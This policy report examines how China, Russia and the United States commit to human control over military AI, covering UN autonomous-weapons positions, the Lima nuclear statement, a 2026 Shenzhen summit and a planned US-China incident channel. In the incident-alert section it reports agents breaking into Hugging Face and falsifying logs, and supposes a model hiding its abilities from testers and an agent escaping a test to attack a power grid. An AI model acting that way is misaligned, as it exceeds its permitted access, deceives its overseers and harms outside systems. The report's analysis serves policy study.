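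These resolutions are not binding, so Russia could have voted for them without taking on any legal obligation. Instead, it repeatedly voted against them, accepting being in a tiny minority to oppose even a request for a report. This suggests that it highly values its freedom to build such weapons.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said at the Geneva talks that it wanted to ban the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these weapons by five characteristics, so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and used the same five characteristics to define the unacceptable ones. The table applies them to a hypothetical drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it recognises, but that its operator can call back.

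| Characteristic of an unacceptable weapon | Does the tank-hunting drone have it? |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes |
| No person intervenes during the whole task | Yes, unless the operator calls it back |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| It attacks regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, it attacks only what it recognises as a tank |
| It learns on its own and develops beyond what people expect | No, its software stays the same |

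China would accept the drone even though no person chose the tank it destroyed. A weapon that nobody could recall would also fall outside the definition as long as its software did not learn in use. China gives up very little by offering to ban weapons with all five characteristics, because hardly any commander would want a weapon that is as dangerous to his own side as to the enemy.

The definition is still some evidence that Chinese diplomats understood the risk. It describes a machine that nobody can stop and that develops beyond its makers' expectations, which is close to what scientists mean by loss of control. The diplomats wrote it eight years before Xi used that term in public about AI. However, they were writing only about weapons, and they may have chosen those characteristics to keep the definition narrow.

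### The decision to use nuclear weapons

China accepted its clearest limit on 16 November 2024, when Xi met Joe Biden in Lima. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for people to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not made this commitment before, though the United States had already done so on its own. The leaders also agreed, in terms too vague to limit anything, that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

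China probably gave up little that it wanted, because a leader determined to command the army personally has no reason to let a computer start a nuclear war. But the statement had some drawbacks for Beijing. Chinese officials dislike discussing their nuclear forces with Washington, and because Beijing published the commitment itself, it would be embarrassed if a defector or a leaked document revealed a violation.

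The wording also leaves a large gap because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. If AI wrongly reported an incoming attack and gave a president six minutes to respond, the statement would still be satisfied because a person would make the decision. Putin's story about Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a false warning in 1983, is about this danger. An arrangement to address it would have to cover early-warning systems, for instance by requiring people to check the AI's warning against a separate radar before passing it on.

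Russia has made no similar joint statement with the United States. At Valdai, Putin used the Petrov story to argue for caution but made no commitment.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Two years after Lima, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a much broader agreement. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. In the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. This second version is narrower, perhaps covering only an invasion, whereas the first covers every drone strike.

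The other accounts of the meeting are less definite.

| Who gave the account | What the leaders agreed or discussed | Does it mention military decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, on CNBC | People take part in military decisions; AI does not take major military action on its own | Yes |
| Xinhua, on Xi's remarks | Both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control | No |
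| Trump, to reporters | At least minimal safeguards are a good thing | No |
| Trump, on Fox News | Both leaders want AI regulated for safety and will work on reasonable rules | No |

When asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. VOA reports that the military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

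The Chinese account is the most important one to compare with Bessent's, because Beijing would have to keep the promise. In the Chinese wording that UDN quotes, Xi says what the two countries *should* do about AI in general, so the summary records a proposal from Xi rather than an agreement. He could have meant human control to include a promise about weapons. But Beijing published a specific sentence on nuclear decisions after Lima, and this time it did not publish one on military AI. Either Xi agreed to less than Bessent believes, or he agreed in private and preferred not to commit to it publicly.

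The list of officials in the room also makes a detailed military agreement unlikely. UDN's list of Chinese officials includes vice premier He Lifeng, the finance and foreign ministers, and Cai Qi, who chairs the Party's internet commission. The Americans include the secretaries of state and commerce, the trade representative, and Bessent. Neither list includes a defence minister or a general. The leaders could have agreed on a principle without them, but military commanders would have to work out what it meant in practice.

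Even Bessent's version would let a system make most of the decisions, because the word "involved" is so broad. Suppose a system proposes 120 targets an hour and an officer has to approve each one. He has thirty seconds per target, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to notice that a supposed command post is a school. An officer could also approve a whole attack in advance, let the drones choose what to hit, and still count as involved.

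Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, so he had a reason to describe it generously. His account is best read as an American report of a shared principle, which China has neither confirmed nor contradicted.

### Putin, Trump and Xi

AI did come up when Putin joined the other two leaders in Shenzhen that day. He told a press conference afterwards that they had discussed the various threats created by AI's development. All three broadly agreed, he said, that "some areas" of AI's use needed attention to prevent threats to security, according to the Prime news agency. He did not say which areas. The meeting lasted an hour and a half and also covered nuclear weapons, their spread and UN reform, so the discussion of AI was presumably short.

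None of it reached the joint declaration. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the declaration's four points: UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and preventing nuclear war. The last would have been a natural place to extend the Lima statement to Russia. The three leaders instead reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

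Three days before the meeting, Dmitry Stefanovich, who studies international security at the Russian state research institute IMEMO, told Lenta.ru (2026) that it would be inadvisable for the three leaders to discuss AI in critical weapons systems.

A week later, Putin gave a more positive account to developers at Sberbank's conference. He said that broad international cooperation in applying AI, including in social policy, had been a focus of the wider Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Prime reported. His earlier remarks to journalists about threats concerned a different meeting, so the two accounts do not conflict.

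Russia and the United States have not announced an AI channel like the one China is negotiating with Washington. The three leaders did not agree to hold regular three-way meetings, according to a Reuters report carried by Darik News. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said only that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Moscow and Washington have had centres for exchanging nuclear and missile notifications since 1988. Officers there could pass on a warning about a runaway AI system, but they would need to know that their government wanted them to, and what counted as a runaway system. Russia has joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but that body's priorities do not include warnings about accidents.

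### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have attached their AI talks to their trade talks. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent's and He Lifeng's teams discussed AI during their regular trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of incidents. After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.

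The Chinese descriptions instead emphasize misuse and the UN's role. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's readout of the summit, Xi told Trump they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent AI's misuse and abuse. Those words describe harm done by people, such as criminals or terrorists. Four days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an important pathway towards AI that benefits everyone and said the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Xinhua's version of his remarks does not mention the incident channel.

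Bessent's list of threats is more specific, and includes autonomous agents that nobody can stop and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese negotiators joined that exchange, they would have to discuss dangerous capabilities, which China's compulsory tests mostly don't cover.

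It is unclear how many sessions have been held. The US administration says the talks planned for November would be the first under the new arrangement, but UDN counts the September exchange as the first round. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, the Chinese foreign ministry's Mao Ning did not say and suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026).

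UDN later reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and list of participants through the trade consultations. It is unclear whether the session took place. A delay could have resulted from a dispute over chips rather than from Beijing losing interest. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected.

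### What would set off an alert

The White House did not define which incidents would call for an alert or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Specialists interviewed by VOA made several guesses. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

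During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The case shows how much the choice matters, and the table compares it with three invented ones.

| Incident | Agent enters systems without permission (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Research accident or deliberate attack (Sisson) |
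|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Alert | Only if the damage was serious | Alert |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers | Alert | Alert | Alert if it happened during research |
| Police catch terrorists using a model to plan a biological attack | No alert | No alert, because nobody was hurt | Probably an alert |
| A model in a laboratory hides its abilities from testers | No alert | No alert | Alert |

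The last case, a model that deceives its testers, matters most for loss of control. Such a model has harmed nobody yet, but other laboratories may be about to train one like it. If governments use the channel only to report harm, the warning will come after the damage. But a broader reporting requirement would oblige each country to reveal its laboratories' failures, and some of what their models can do, to its main rival. The two governments will probably start with a narrow requirement.

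Triolo thinks both governments first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, because officials cannot pass on incidents they don't know about. It is also unsettled who would run the channel. Triolo expects it to be technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In China, the China AI Safety and Development Association has the scientists, while the CAC has the power over companies. He Lifeng's trade officials, who are leading the talks, would need help judging whether an AI agent's behaviour was a fault or an attack.

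Crisis calls also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart. An AI incident could happen too fast for such a delay. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and starts attacking a Chinese power grid. If Chinese officials think the attack is deliberate, they may retaliate within hours, and a believable message from Washington could prevent that. Sisson thinks a message about an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

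Aalok Mehta of CSIS also doubts that a hotline will be worth much by itself. He said in Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) that its value depends on who staffs it and how far each government makes it a priority. The link to trade also puts the AI talks at risk. The trade truce between the two countries expires by 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). If it collapses, the officials who run the AI talks will be busy with tariffs, and one side might suspend talks on both in anger.

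### Slowing down

Beijing has not offered to slow its own AI laboratories if its rivals slow theirs, as a government that feared losing control of AI might. Its state press treated Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace as a plan to contain China, and none of Xi's speeches on human control proposes a pause or a limit on what developers may build. In his post before the September summit, Trump claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". He is an unreliable source on Chinese policy, but nothing Beijing has published contradicts him on slowing development.

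China has an obvious motive for refusing, because American companies would keep their lead if every laboratory stopped at its present level. The United States also warns of shared dangers while tightening limits on chips, so Chinese officials can easily suspect that safety is a pretext. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

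China would benefit more from a slowdown in which both countries limited every training run to the computing power that the best Chinese laboratories can already use. This would hold back American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. If Beijing feared AI and also wanted to gain on the United States, it would have good reason to propose such a limit. It has not done so. This may be because it doubts Washington would agree, does not want foreigners inspecting its data centres, expects to need more computing power itself, or is not very afraid of AI.

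Moscow has even less reason to stop. Its laboratories are too far behind to be close to a dangerous breakthrough, so by promising to slow down, Russia would give up little and reassure nobody. Putin has told his officials not to hold developers back with heavy regulation. Russia is strong in the use of military AI, so accepting limits there would be a meaningful concession, but it votes against even requesting a report on the subject.

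### Which promises cost something, and which anyone could check

In CSET's terms, a published promise ties a government's hands, while an incident channel would impose costs in instalments.

| Commitment | What the government gives up | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| China's proposed ban at the UN | A weapon that hardly anyone wants | Hardly; much depends on software |
| China's nuclear statement, 2024 | The option of automatic launch, which it probably did not want | No, short of access to its command system |
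| The Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Unclear, since Beijing has published no such promise | No |
| US-China incident channel | Secrecy about serious accidents, if the trigger is broad | Partly, when an incident becomes public anyway |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | Yes, by the experts who take part |
| Russia's agreement that AI threats need attention | Nothing | No |

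Promises about military AI are the hardest to check because they depend on software. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but a drone that needs an operator's permission to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, and an update could change one into the other overnight. Governments could agree to keep secure records of who approved each attack and show them to inspectors later, but China and Russia are unlikely to allow that while they see the inspectors' governments as enemies.

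The Lima statement commits Beijing slightly more than the Shenzhen understanding does, although it covers much less. Beijing published the Lima statement in its own words and can be held to it. If China deployed a weapon that broke the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it, Beijing could truthfully reply that it had never announced such a rule.

The incident channel could become the best evidence of the group, because it would require Beijing to do something unpleasant more than once. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the present relationship allows. Bresnick also has modest hopes and calls a conversation about how each side sees the risks the "low-hanging fruit". That conversation would require almost no sacrifice, but a real alert would require much more. If a Chinese AI agent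 escaped from a test and Beijing told Washington before anyone else had noticed, Beijing would be admitting a failure to a rival to prevent a worse one.
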